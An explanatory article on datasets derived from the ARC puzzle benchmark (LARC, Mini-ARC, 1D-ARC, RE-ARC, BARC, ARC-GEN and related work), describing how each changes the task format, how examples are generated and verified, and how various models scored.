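# Datasets derived from ARC: RE-ARC, LARC, BARC, 1D-ARC and Mini-ARC

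## What an ARC task is, and which parts the derived datasets change

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a person or a machine learns an unfamiliar skill. Each puzzle, called a task, has its own hidden rule, which the solver must work out from a few solved examples and apply to one or more unsolved cases. People find most of the tasks easy, but computer programs failed at most of them until 2024.

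The ARC corpus is small, which makes it awkward to train on and experiment with, so researchers have built other datasets from it, including LARC, Mini-ARC, 1D-ARC, RE-ARC and BARC. These five each keep most of the ARC format and change one part: the number of examples, the medium of the instructions, the size or shape of the grid, or the rule.

### The format of a task

An ARC grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells. Each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs read as the digits 0 to 9. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual number of pairs in a task as two to five. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on a public competition to solve the corpus, gives the median as three. Each task also has one or more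 test inputs, and the solver has two attempts at drawing the output grid for each.

Solving a task requires no language or schooling. Chollet limited the assumed knowledge to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the expectations children acquire very early. Xu and colleagues list four kinds: that objects hold together and persist, that some objects pursue goals, how to count and compare small numbers, and the basics of shape and distance.

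Task 543a7ed5 is a typical public training task. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) gives its rule in words and code. Every grid is 15 by 15 cells, with three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, on a cyan background. The output adds a green border one cell wide around the outside of each rectangle and fills any hole with yellow. The task has two demonstration pairs and one test input. In the first pair, only the largest rectangle is hollow. In the second, two are hollow, and one of the holes is off centre. All three rectangles in the test input are hollow.

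Scoring is by exact match, with no partial credit, as Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, their survey of work on the benchmark. In the first pair of task 543a7ed5, the rule changes only 60 of the 225 cells, so a solver that returned the input unchanged would get 73% of the cells right but score zero. The usual measure, pass@2, is the share of tasks for which either of a solver's two best answers is exactly right.

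### The test sets and current scores

The 2019 corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from a successor. It has 400 public training tasks, which are fairly easy and introduce the core knowledge a solver needs, and 400 harder public evaluation tasks for researchers to test their own systems. Another 200 tasks are hidden. Half of these are fully private and are used to rank programs that run without internet access. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition of the same name, uses the other half to test commercial models. It added this semi-private set in mid-2024, according to its *ARC-AGI-1*. These tasks may leak because testing a commercial model means sending them to somebody else's servers.

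Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. In a New York University study, ten paid online workers tried each public evaluation task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same grid format and the same kind of demonstration pairs. It has 1,000 public training tasks, plus public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the organisers made it harder by removing evaluation tasks that a brute-force search could solve and writing new ones in which several rules interact, a rule applies differently depending on context, or a shape stands for something beyond its appearance. They also tested the candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego and kept for evaluation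 only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

Both sets are now nearly too easy to test the strongest systems. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the top entry in that year's competition, whose winning programs can run offline, reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

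### How programs attack a task

Solvers approach a task in two broad ways, induction and transduction. An inductive solver writes a program for the rule, then runs it on the test input. For 543a7ed5, the program might find each pink shape, paint the ring of cells around it green, and turn any cyan cells enclosed by pink to yellow. The solver can check the program by running it on the demonstration inputs, since a program that fails to reproduce the demonstration outputs is wrong. A transductive solver, such as a neural network, takes the demonstration pairs and the test input and predicts the 225 cells of the answer directly, without writing down a rule.

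Many inductive solvers write their programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with operations suited to one kind of problem. For ARC, these operations edit grids, for example by reflecting a grid or filling an enclosed region. ARC comes without a DSL, and Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues attribute much of its difficulty to this in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021). Anyone designing a DSL for ARC has to guess which operations the unseen tasks will need. With too few operations, the language can't express some rules, and with too many, the number of possible programs becomes enormous. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, relied on brute-force program search and solved 20% of the private tasks.

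Test-time training came later and is mostly used with transduction. Before attempting a task, the solver briefly trains its model further on that task's demonstration pairs, which produces a slightly different model for each task. At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues knew of no transductive system with a fixed model that scored above 11%, whereas the ARChitects, the team that won that year's competition, scored 53.5% on the private tasks with test-time training.

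### Why so few pairs are a problem

ARC has few examples by design. Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for, and a capable solver should need only a handful of pairs to find a rule. Examples are also scarce because, according to Moffitt, people built all of them by hand over several months. The complete public training set takes up 1.44 megabytes.

Deep learning ordinarily fits a network to thousands or millions of examples of the same mapping from input to output, but ARC has perhaps three examples of each mapping, and the next task uses a different one. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a 2026 paper on a solver without neural networks, Case and Danger consider two to six examples too few for traditional deep learning. The early results support this view. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, and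 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers only prompted it with them. Training on internet text was a poor substitute for more examples because, as Moffitt points out, little else online looks like an ARC task.

The shortage also hampers experiments, which was Hodel's main complaint in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024). He observed that many people had tried to solve ARC, but basic scientific experiments were missing. One simple experiment would be to train a separate model on each task, using the same number of examples for each, and measure how well it handles new examples of that task. Averaged over 400 tasks, the results would show which architectures and training methods learn from the fewest examples. Another would test whether models learn faster when the examples go from easy to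 hard. Neither is feasible with three pairs per task, because none are left over for testing. Hodel doubted that such experiments would directly show much about which approach could solve ARC, where the solver has to cope with rules it has never seen, but he thought they might still yield useful insights.

A small set of examples also makes it hard to tell whether a program has captured the rule. Every grid in task 543a7ed5 has three pink rectangles on a 15 by 15 cyan background, so a program that works only under those conditions would pass. Having few examples also makes cheating easy. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship asked for the shortest possible program for each of the 400 training tasks. If the organisers had checked entries only against the original pairs, contestants could have ignored the rule and stored the expected output grids in compressed form. Moffitt therefore generated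 hundreds of new examples for every task, so storing the answers takes far too many characters to be competitive.

### Why rotating and recolouring is a weak remedy

The easiest way to get more training examples is symmetry augmentation, which means rotating, reflecting or recolouring existing grids. In theory this can produce a huge number of examples, since rotations and reflections give eight versions of a square grid and ten colours can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways.

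Rotating or recolouring existing examples adds very little variety. Rotating the first pair of 543a7ed5 by a quarter turn gives a valid example of the rule, but it has the same three rectangles, with the same sizes and spacing, and still only one is hollow. Neither change can produce a fourth rectangle, a hole of a new size or a larger grid. Hodel dismissed fixed augmentation schemes partly for this reason.

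His more serious objection was that augmentation can break examples. If *T* is the rule and *g* is the symmetry, augmentation turns a correct pair, *x* and *T*(*x*), into *g*(*x*) and *g*(*T*(*x*)). The new pair obeys the original rule only if *T*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*T*(*x*)), meaning that applying the rule and the symmetry gives the same result in either order. This holds for quarter turns in 543a7ed5, because rotating a grid doesn't change what counts as a border or a hole. In another task that Xu and colleagues describe, an object moves down by one cell, and quarter turns break the examples because the object then moves sideways.

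Recolouring fails whenever the rule depends on a particular colour. For example, swapping green and red throughout the first pair of 543a7ed5 leaves the input grid unchanged, because it contains neither colour, but turns the borders in the output red. The training data then contain two identical inputs with different answers.

Applying the same change to every pair in a task and to its test input avoids the contradiction. But it creates a new task with a slightly different rule (red borders in place of green), and the original rule still has only its two pairs. Augmentation of this kind helps a solver that must handle many tasks. The ARChitects used augmentation extensively, and they also chose among candidate answers by checking which ones stayed stable when the task was transformed. The technique does little for a researcher who wants a thousand different examples of one rule.

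### What each derived dataset changes

The derived datasets add new material, and they differ in which part of the task they replace. LARC (Acquaviva et al.) replaces the demonstration pairs with instructions that people wrote in plain English. Mini-ARC (Kim et al.) and 1D-ARC (Xu et al.) keep the pairs but simplify the grids, which 1D-ARC reduces to a single row of cells. For each of the 400 training tasks, RE-ARC (Hodel) supplies a program that generates new pairs on demand. BARC (Li et al.) uses language models to derive both new rules and new grids from handwritten programs.

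| Dataset | Year | Authors | What it changes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARC | 2021 | Acquaviva and colleagues | Medium: words in place of demonstration pairs | Successful instructions for 354 of 400 tasks |
| Mini-ARC | 2022 | Kim and colleagues | Grid size: small grids | 149 tasks |
| 1D-ARC | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | Grid shape: one row | Several types of task |
| RE-ARC | 2024 | Hodel | Number of pairs: many more for known rules | At least 10,000 possible pairs for each of 400 tasks |
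| BARC | 2024 | Li and colleagues | Rule: new tasks | About 400,000 tasks |

The sizes of the two largest datasets are given in different units. RE-ARC can produce at least four million pairs, but they illustrate only 400 rules, all from the original training set. BARC contains 400,000 tasks, each with its own handful of pairs.

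## LARC, Mini-ARC and 1D-ARC: tasks put into words, on small grids and on a single line

LARC, Mini-ARC and 1D-ARC are too small to train a solver on by themselves. They are more useful for finding out what makes an ARC task hard, because each removes one source of difficulty. LARC removes the need to infer the rule, Mini-ARC removes large grids of varying size, and 1D-ARC removes the second dimension.

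### LARC: one person describes, another builds

Acquaviva and colleagues, who created LARC (Language-complete ARC), wanted to know how people mentally represent ARC tasks. They couldn't observe this directly, so they studied the instructions people give each other, which they called natural programs. A natural program is anything one person can write and another can follow to produce an output that is either right or wrong. By this definition, an ARC task's demonstration pairs are already a natural program, and LARC adds a second one in words.

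The researchers collected the instructions through a two-player game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online work. One player, the describer, saw the demonstration pairs and wrote instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input grid, how big the output grid should be, and how to make the output. The describer then had to solve the test input. About a quarter of these attempts failed, and the researchers discarded the descriptions that went with them. Describers could also read earlier descriptions of the same task that had passed this check, so they didn't have to work out the rule from scratch. The other player, the builder, received the description and a test input but no demonstration pairs, and drew the output with tools for painting cells, copying shapes and filling regions.

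Of the 373 people who took part, 50 did not finish, which left 323 for the analysis. They earned $6 for 45 minutes' work, plus 25 cents for each success.

For 354 of the 400 tasks (88%), at least one builder drew the correct output from a description, though individual builders succeeded only about half the time. The task figure is higher because a task needs only one success to count. If each attempt had even odds, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. People can therefore put most ARC rules into words, but a typical description was much less reliable than the 88% suggests. Builders didn't improve with practice, probably because they had no control over the quality of the descriptions they received.

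### Choosing which descriptions to test

Finding a good description takes a lot of work, since describers and builders both make mistakes and several builders have to try a description to show whether it works. Acquaviva and colleagues treated this as a bandit problem, a standard problem in statistics named after slot machines with unknown odds. Each task is a casino, and each possible description is a slot machine that pays out when a builder succeeds. Their algorithm favoured tasks where the quality of the best descriptions was most uncertain.

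For each task, the algorithm then either requested a new description or tested an old one. It requested a new one if *K* ≤ *M*^β, where *K* was the number of descriptions so far, *M* was the number of attempts builders had made using them, and β was one minus the success rate of the best description. After ten attempts, a task whose best description worked 90% of the time would get another only if it had one so far (10^0.1 is about 1.3). A task whose best description worked 10% of the time would get another if it had fewer than eight (10^0.9 is about 7.9). Collecting the dataset this way cost $3,667. The researchers estimated that simply gathering 20 annotations per task would have cost at least $10,800.

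### What people put in their instructions

The researchers labelled 532 randomly chosen phrases from the successful descriptions, 22% of the total, with 17 tags. Phrases tagged as procedure are direct commands, such as "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow". Framing phrases describe what to look for, such as one or two squares of the same colour on a black background. Validation phrases help the builder check the result, as in "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other". Framing and validation were each about as common as procedure.

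Acquaviva and colleagues inferred that describers expect their commands to be ambiguous and add the rest of the text to clarify them. But some of the framing may come from the form, because its first section asked what the builder should expect to see.

The descriptions also used a wide range of concepts. About half the phrases mentioned objects, and three quarters of those described where the objects were. A describer can write that one shape should "bump into" another and expect the builder to understand, but a programmer has to choose a precisely defined operation.

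### Turning the instructions into programs

To find out whether software could follow the same instructions, Acquaviva and colleagues wrote a DSL with 103 operations, loosely based on concepts in the descriptions. They trained a program-writing system on 200 tasks and tested it on 183 others. When it had demonstration pairs, the system used a strategy called generate and check:

P_synth(prog | natprog) ∝ P_gen(prog | natprog) × 1[prog ⊢ IO]

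Here *natprog* is the natural program (the pairs, the words or both) and *prog* is a candidate program in the DSL. P_gen is the probability the system's generator assigns to the candidate. The last factor is 1 if the candidate turns every demonstration input into the correct output, and 0 otherwise. The system searched for 12 minutes on each task, trying candidates from most to least probable, and kept the three most probable ones that passed this check. It solved the task if any of the three produced the correct test output.

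The system solved 18 of the 183 tasks with demonstration pairs alone, 22 with pairs and words, and never more than one with words alone. Pairs let it check candidate programs, so the correct one can appear anywhere in the search. Without pairs, the correct program must be among the generator's first three guesses, which is much harder because 103 operations can form about 11.6 billion sequences of length five.

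The evidence that words helped is weaker. Adding the human descriptions to the pairs lowered the score from 18 tasks to 16. It rose to 22 only when the researchers also trained the generator on artificial descriptions, which they made by writing an English phrase for each operation and joining the phrases to match made-up programs. The researchers called their overall results "still comically bad", and a gain of four tasks from a single training run is small.

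The LARC researchers had to keep adding operations to the DSL and were never sure that it covered every task. Their method also assumed that each piece of a description corresponds to a piece of code, which isn't true of framing or validation.

### LARC and newer language models

GPT-4 did better in 2023 without a DSL. Acquaviva and colleagues converted the 354 successfully described tasks to text and asked it for the output grids directly, giving it the example pairs, the descriptions or both. It solved 109 tasks in at least one condition and did best with both. It failed one task with the description alone because "drilling a hole" was ambiguous without a picture. It failed another with the pairs alone because it used the right colours but didn't match them to the sizes of the shapes.

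Ye, Wang and Wang (2026) later used LARC in *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* to train a small vision model, with 18 million parameters, that predicts the output grid as an image. Their text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (word fragments), but the raw descriptions average 154, so they had the language model DeepSeek-V3 condense each one into a short rule. During training, the vision model learned to bring its internal representation of a task close to the encoded rule. They removed the language component before testing because unseen tasks come without descriptions.

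The condensed descriptions raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks solved at the first attempt from 49.75% to 50.62%, or three to four tasks. The raw descriptions, cut off at 77 tokens, lowered it to 47.75%. On pass@2, the model trained with condensed descriptions scored slightly worse than the one trained without descriptions (55.37% against 55.63%), so Ye and colleagues' results give little reason to think that training with LARC descriptions produces a better solver. LARC has had more influence on training data, since it inspired the written descriptions in BARC's seeds.

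Other researchers cite LARC as evidence of how people think, but they disagree about how much it shows. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a program-writing solver, says the descriptions confirm that people represent ARC tasks in terms of objects. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) concludes only that people can express their solutions as rules, and says nobody knows whether they find those solutions by composing something like a program. LARC can't answer that question, because describers wrote their instructions after working out the rule.

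Recent solvers still tend to run rules as code. In *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces a set of analogy tasks, a language model turns each candidate rule into a program and the solver checks it against the examples. The stated reason is that rules in words are often ambiguous or self-contradictory. But some ARCANA rules are hard to express in code, the same problem the LARC researchers had with their DSL.

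### Mini-ARC: tasks on 5 by 5 grids

An ARC solver has to find the rule and also handle grids of very different sizes. In *Playgrounds for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Kim, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues (2022) considered the varying sizes an unnecessary burden for early research and fixed every grid in Mini-ARC at 5 by 5. An odd width gives the grid a central cell, and a square grid suits rules that involve rotation. They rejected 3 by 3 because rotations and reflections become hard to tell apart on a grid that small.

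They invited 25 colleagues to a two-day event, where the participants spent two hours solving ARC tasks and four hours inventing new ones, each with at least four pairs. Organisers reviewed the submissions and approved 150, though later tests use 149. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories:

- movement, such as flipping the whole grid
- colour, such as swapping two colours
- object, where a shape of two or more cells has to move
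- number, such as counting the cells of each colour
- geometry, such as giving a whole row or column one colour
- common sense, such as finding a way through a maze or catching raindrops in a container

Twenty people then solved some of the tasks, excluding the common-sense ones, in an online editor called O2ARC (Object-Oriented ARC), which logged every action. O2ARC adds operations such as flip, rotate, cut and undo to the basic ARC editor, so the recorded trace can show what the solver had in mind. In one task, the output is the input flipped along its diagonal. One participant used flip and rotate, so the trace contains a method that works for any grid. Another got the same answer by recolouring the cells one at a time, but those actions would not solve a different input.

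Kim and colleagues suspected that small grids encourage the second kind of trace because recolouring a few cells by hand is easy. They also cautioned that the 5 by 5 limit may have restricted the task designers' creativity, and that Mini-ARC alone is therefore a poor measure of general intelligence.

The editor has stayed in use longer than the traces. *ARCLE* (2024) turned the editor's operations into an environment where programs can learn to solve ARC tasks by trial and error. In *ARCTraj*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the editor to record 10,672 human attempts at the 400 original training tasks.

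In 2023, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 35 of 149 Mini-ARC tasks (23%), only slightly more than the 20% it solved of the full-size ARC training tasks (81 of 400). In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a later model, GPT-4o, solved 8% of Mini-ARC tasks when it saw the grids as images, and 20% when it first described each image in words. It described each image separately, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. The researchers also reviewed 50 of the tasks by hand and traced 39 of the 44 image-only errors to misread grids.

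*DiARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) lists Mini-ARC scores of 30% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 29% for DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models. The paper's own version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 97%. It started from the NVARC model, whose training data included Mini-ARC, so the 97% doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Mini-ARC is also the name of an unrelated solver, Paul Fletcher-Hill's small transformer model for ARC tasks (2024), which Moffitt lists among earlier work.

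### 1D-ARC: tasks on a single row

1D-ARC came out of an attempt to explain why GPT-4 failed at tasks that a simple program could solve. Xu and colleagues chose 50 ARC tasks that ARGA, their earlier search program, had solved with only 15 functions. They wrote each grid as text, row by row. With the best format they tried, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50 tasks and gave correct reasoning for only three of those 13.

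Xu and colleagues suspected that converting grids to text was breaking up the objects. In the text, the cells of a horizontal line stay together, but those of a vertical line are separated. On a grid ten cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are ten places apart. To test this, they made 50 horizontal and 50 vertical versions of each of three kinds of task. The versions differ only by a quarter turn, so the rule is equally complicated in both. On the Fill tasks, GPT-4 solved 46 of the 50 horizontal versions and one of the 50 vertical ones.

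1D-ARC applies rules from ARC tasks, such as recolouring objects by size, to grids with a single row of cells. It has 18 types of task, and the researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 of each. GPT-4 did better than on the easy ARC tasks but still solved only 374 of the 900, or 42%. Objects in a single row are not split across lines of text, so such splitting was only part of GPT-4's difficulty with ARC. It solved 33 of the 50 tasks that involved moving an object by one cell, but only 12 of the 50 that involved moving it by three.

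Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of objects instead of the raw grid. ARGA found the objects and recorded properties such as their colour, size and position. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved with each representation.

| Task type | Grid as text | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |
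| 1D-ARC: Move 3 Pixels | 12 | 49 |
| 1D-ARC: Mirror | 10 | 13 |
| 1D-ARC: Recolor by Odd Even | 16 | 13 |

The large gap in scores between horizontal and vertical Fill tasks disappeared, and GPT-4's total on 1D-ARC doubled to 757 of 900 (84%). Scores on Mirror and Recolor by Odd Even barely changed or fell, so the objects' locations aren't always enough to solve a task.

The object lists also did more than help GPT-4 read the grid, because ARGA can divide a grid into objects in several ways and the researchers used the division that ARGA selected as best for solving each task. Xu and colleagues therefore credit the results to ARGA and GPT-4 together. With the lists, the score rose from 13 to 23 on the 50 easy ARC tasks, all of which ARGA could already solve alone, but only from 81 to 97 on the 400 tasks of the full training set.

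These results are for 2023 models. Newer scores on 1D-ARC come mostly from small or specialised systems. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which represents objects as vectors and searches for rules about them, solved 83%. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports that a logic-based rule finder improved the scores of two small Qwen3 models, and that the smaller model gained more.

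Yang and colleagues started from a Qwen3 model that solved 96% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only 43% of 1D-ARC, and their extra training raised the 1D-ARC score to 46%. The model had two attempts per test input on ARC-AGI-1 and one on 1D-ARC, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Heavy training on two-dimensional grids evidently doesn't guarantee success on simpler tasks in an unfamiliar shape. GPT-4, at 52%, is the only general-purpose commercial model with a 1D-ARC score in their comparison.

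The best commercial models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so they can no longer have much trouble with vertical objects. But in 2025, the way a grid was presented still greatly affected how well reasoning models did. On ConceptARC, another set of ARC-like tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 71% when it received the grids as text and 8% when it received images. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on images can understate how well a model can identify the rule.

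## RE-ARC: new examples for the 400 original training tasks

RE-ARC, short for Reverse-Engineering the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, supplies many more examples for each of the 400 public training tasks. For every task, Hodel wrote a generator that makes new pairs of input and output grids, and a verifier that computes the correct output for an input grid, which provides a check on the generator. He also released a set of 1,000 pairs per task, 400,000 in all, and several later solvers were trained on it.

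### How a generator makes an example

For each task, Hodel tried to separate what the rule requires from what happens to stay the same in the original examples. If all the original grids are one size but the rule works at any size, his generator varies the size. He kept ARC's limits on colours and grid size.

A generator first chooses a random value for each quantity that the rule leaves free, such as the grid's height and width, the number of objects and their colours. It chooses each value separately unless one depends on another, and the ranges are as wide as Hodel considered reasonable. Where the number of objects doesn't matter, an example may have one object or many.

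Next, the generator draws the objects. To make a random shape, it picks a target number of cells and adds neighbouring cells until it reaches that number. It then tries a free spot on the grid and rejects that spot if the object would cover something it shouldn't. In tasks where most attempts would fail, it picks from a list of places that are sure to work.

The generator very often draws the input and output together. In task 543a7ed5, for example, a program can paint each rectangle on both grids and add the border only to the output. When a rule is easier to apply backwards, the generator makes the output first and derives the input from it. If orientation doesn't matter, it can finish by rotating or reflecting both grids.

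The verifier then computes an output from the input grid alone, and RE-ARC keeps the pair only if the verifier's and generator's outputs match. Checking so many examples by eye would be impractical, and Hodel expected people to make careless mistakes on the complicated ones. He wrote the verifiers entirely in a DSL he published in 2023, often adapting his earlier solutions to the tasks. The median generator has 40 lines, and the median verifier uses 18 DSL operations.

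Most generators can produce far more than the minimum of 10,000 different examples. For the median task, RE-ARC makes about 1,000 distinct, verified examples a second. Some tasks are much slower because their generators often produce invalid pairs or duplicates.

### Easier and harder examples

Each generator accepts a lower and an upper bound between 0 and 1, which limit its random choices. If a grid's height can range from 1 to 30, the bounds [1/3, 1] restrict it to between 10 and 30. The same bounds apply to every quantity that tends to make an example harder as it grows, including the number of objects, the number of colours and the distance an object has to travel. A researcher could train a model on examples made with [0, 0.5] and test it on examples made with [0.5, 1] to see whether it can handle harder cases of a rule it was trained on.

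This control is crude because the quantities compete for space. More objects and bigger objects both make an example harder, but no grid can hold the largest number of the largest objects. Very narrow bounds can also leave no possible values. Hodel therefore suggested measuring difficulty after generation, and offered two scores. One is the average of the random numbers drawn while making the example. He called it heavily flawed, partly because it includes numbers from failed attempts, and partly because it gives the number of objects the same weight as the size of a single object. The other score is

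(*P*/1800 + *S*/10 + *O*/*P*) / 3

Here *P* is the number of cells, *S* is the number of colours and *O* is the number of objects. An object is any group of cells of one colour that connect horizontally or vertically. 1,800 is the number of cells in two grids of the maximum size. For example, a pair of 15 by 15 grids has 450 cells. With four colours, as in 543a7ed5, and an assumed 12 objects, its score is (0.25 + 0.4 + 0.027)/3, or about 0.23.

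The number of objects hardly affects this result. Doubling the number to 24 would add less than 0.01, whereas a fifth colour would add 0.033. Neither score measures novelty, which Hodel considered important but left out because it depends on what the solver has seen before. He meant the scores mainly as inspiration and expected researchers to design measures suited to their own experiments.

### Widening the rule

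In 543a7ed5, RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid, which are the same in all the original examples. Moffitt describes this as an extended task. If *T* is the original rule and *S* is the set of inputs it applies to, RE-ARC uses a rule *T′* on a larger set *S′*, where

*S* ⊆ *S′*, and *T′*(*s*) = *T*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*

The two rules give the same answer on grids like the originals, so a program that looks only for pink rectangles would solve the original task but fail on many RE-ARC examples. RE-ARC is therefore a stricter test of whether a program follows the general rule, as long as Hodel's general rule is the right one.

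The original examples don't show how far a task's rule extends. Someone who has seen only pink rectangles can't know whether a blue one should get a border too. Hodel wanted most people who knew only the original examples to be able to solve any new example within three guesses, but he could not guarantee this. In practice, he defined each widened task as the set of input-output pairs that its generator can produce and its verifier reproduces.

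A match between generator and verifier shows only that two programs by the same person implement the same rule. If Hodel misread a task, or widened it in a way other people wouldn't expect, both programs could contain the mistake and every pair would still pass. The original pairs provide a partial check, and the verifier reproduces all of them for 389 of the 400 tasks. In five of the other 11, either the original examples contained errors or Hodel had slightly changed the rule. In the remaining six, the verifier fails on one original example.

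P-ARC, a later set of ARC-like tasks introduced in *PotARCin* (2026), added a human check. For each task, someone other than its author looked at 50 or more generated examples to confirm that they followed the intended rule.

### ARC-GEN: staying close to the originals

ARC-GEN, which Moffitt developed at Google in 2025, also has a generator for each of the 400 tasks, but it imitates the original examples. For task 543a7ed5, it keeps the original colours, grid size and number of rectangles unless the user asks for something else. Only the rectangles' positions, sizes and holes vary.

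The function that draws the grids accepts these details as arguments and picks random values for any the user omits. Moffitt worked out by hand which values recreate each original example, and a validation program confirms that ARC-GEN reproduces all of them. This check guards against generators that are too narrow. A generator for 543a7ed5 would be easier to write if it never drew hollow rectangles, but then a program that ignored holes would pass every test. Users can also widen the range of examples by passing their own values, such as eight rectangles on a 28 by 28 grid.

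The code-golf championship's 100,000 test examples came from ARC-GEN. RE-ARC would have been a poor choice because entrants had to solve the original tasks, and a program that handles only pink rectangles can solve a task whose original rectangles are all pink. Moffitt ran the handwritten BARC programs for 108 of the tasks. They passed on all 108 tasks with ARC-GEN's examples but on only four with RE-ARC's.

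RE-ARC's verifiers also gave the right output for ARC-GEN's examples in all 400 tasks. This is better evidence that Hodel understood the rules than the agreement between his own generators and verifiers, though it covers only grids that resemble the originals.

ARC-GEN's examples are less varied than RE-ARC's. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted the different sizes and shapes of output grid for each task and found a median of 16 in ARC-GEN and 216 in RE-ARC. They widened ARC-GEN's ranges before training on it. Moffitt did not test which of the two makes better training data. In March 2026, Moffitt extended ARC-GEN to 500 tasks from ARC-AGI-2.

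### ARC-TGI: generating whole tasks

RE-ARC generates each pair independently, but a solver has to infer the rule from several pairs together. If none of the demonstration pairs for 543a7ed5 had a hollow rectangle, a solver could not learn from them that holes turn yellow.

*ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses generators that produce a whole task at a time. A generator rejects a set of pairs if, for example, the test input contains a colour that the demonstration pairs lack. In one task, 3 by 3 objects and 5 by 5 objects follow different rules, so the generator always includes a demonstration of each. ARC-TGI has 461 generators, including 215 for ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 66 for ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Language models drafted much of the code, and people revised each generator after looking at repeated samples. Every generated task comes with a written explanation of the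 steps from input to output.

Training on ARC-TGI helped two of the three small open models that Lehmann and colleagues tried. On new tasks from the same generators, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 6% to 17% and Phi-4 from 8% to 16%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 9% to 6%. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 also scored higher than copies trained on the original ARC training set, but still below 10%.

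*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) used the generators to change grid size while keeping the rule the same. It trained three small language models on small grids and tested them on large ones, then did the reverse. Accuracy fell sharply, so what the models had learned depended partly on the size of their training grids.

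### One model for each task

In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) carried out Hodel's proposed experiment on 302 tasks, with one model per task. They first trained a very small transformer, with 1.7 million parameters, on all of RE-ARC, then trained a separate version on 400 examples of each task. On 210 of the 302 tasks, the model got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids.

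Ingram and Merritt concluded that the model learns local patterns but can't combine them into a correct grid, and they blamed the transformer design. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. They sorted the RE-ARC tasks into nine categories and judged 35% of them poorly suited to transformers.

The cell scores are weak evidence that the models had learned local patterns, because copying the input can get most of the cells right, as it does in the first pair of task 543a7ed5.

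Ingram and Merritt had better evidence from ViTARC, an earlier project that trained a separate vision model on up to a million examples of each task. Those models solved an average of 52% of the test examples in the categories they rated least suitable for transformers, and 78% in the category they rated most suitable. The model for one task, which involved packing shapes into a space, solved none. A model may therefore fail to learn a particular rule even from a million examples.

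Ingram and Merritt also tested their general model on ARC-AGI-2, where it got 0.34% of the grids right, compared with 2.34% on RE-ARC. Training on RE-ARC raised the share of correct ARC-AGI-2 cells from 71.6% to 89.5%. The low grid score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that RE-ARC is bad training data, because a model that solves so few RE-ARC examples has learned little that it could transfer.

### Re-ARC2 and the CHARM experiments

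RE-ARC made a large difference to a stronger solver. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, built CHARM, a small network that applies the same few layers repeatedly to refine its answer. For each task, CHARM also learns a list of numbers that represents the rule. They compared two ways of storing these lists:

- The full task table has a separate list for every rotated or recoloured version of every task, about 449 million numbers in total on ARC-AGI-1.
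- The compact table builds each list from shared parts for the task, the rotation and the recolouring, plus a small correction. It needs about 30 million numbers.

Every model in the comparison trained on rotated and recoloured examples, so the experiments measured how much new examples help beyond symmetry augmentation. On ARC-AGI-1, adding RE-ARC raised pass@2 from 60.0% to 78.5% with the full table and from 64.9% to 80.7% with the compact one. The two compact scores come from slightly different designs. With the design held fixed, the gain was 15 or 18 points. RE-ARC covers only the 400 training tasks, so its extra examples improved CHARM's performance on 400 tasks with different rules.

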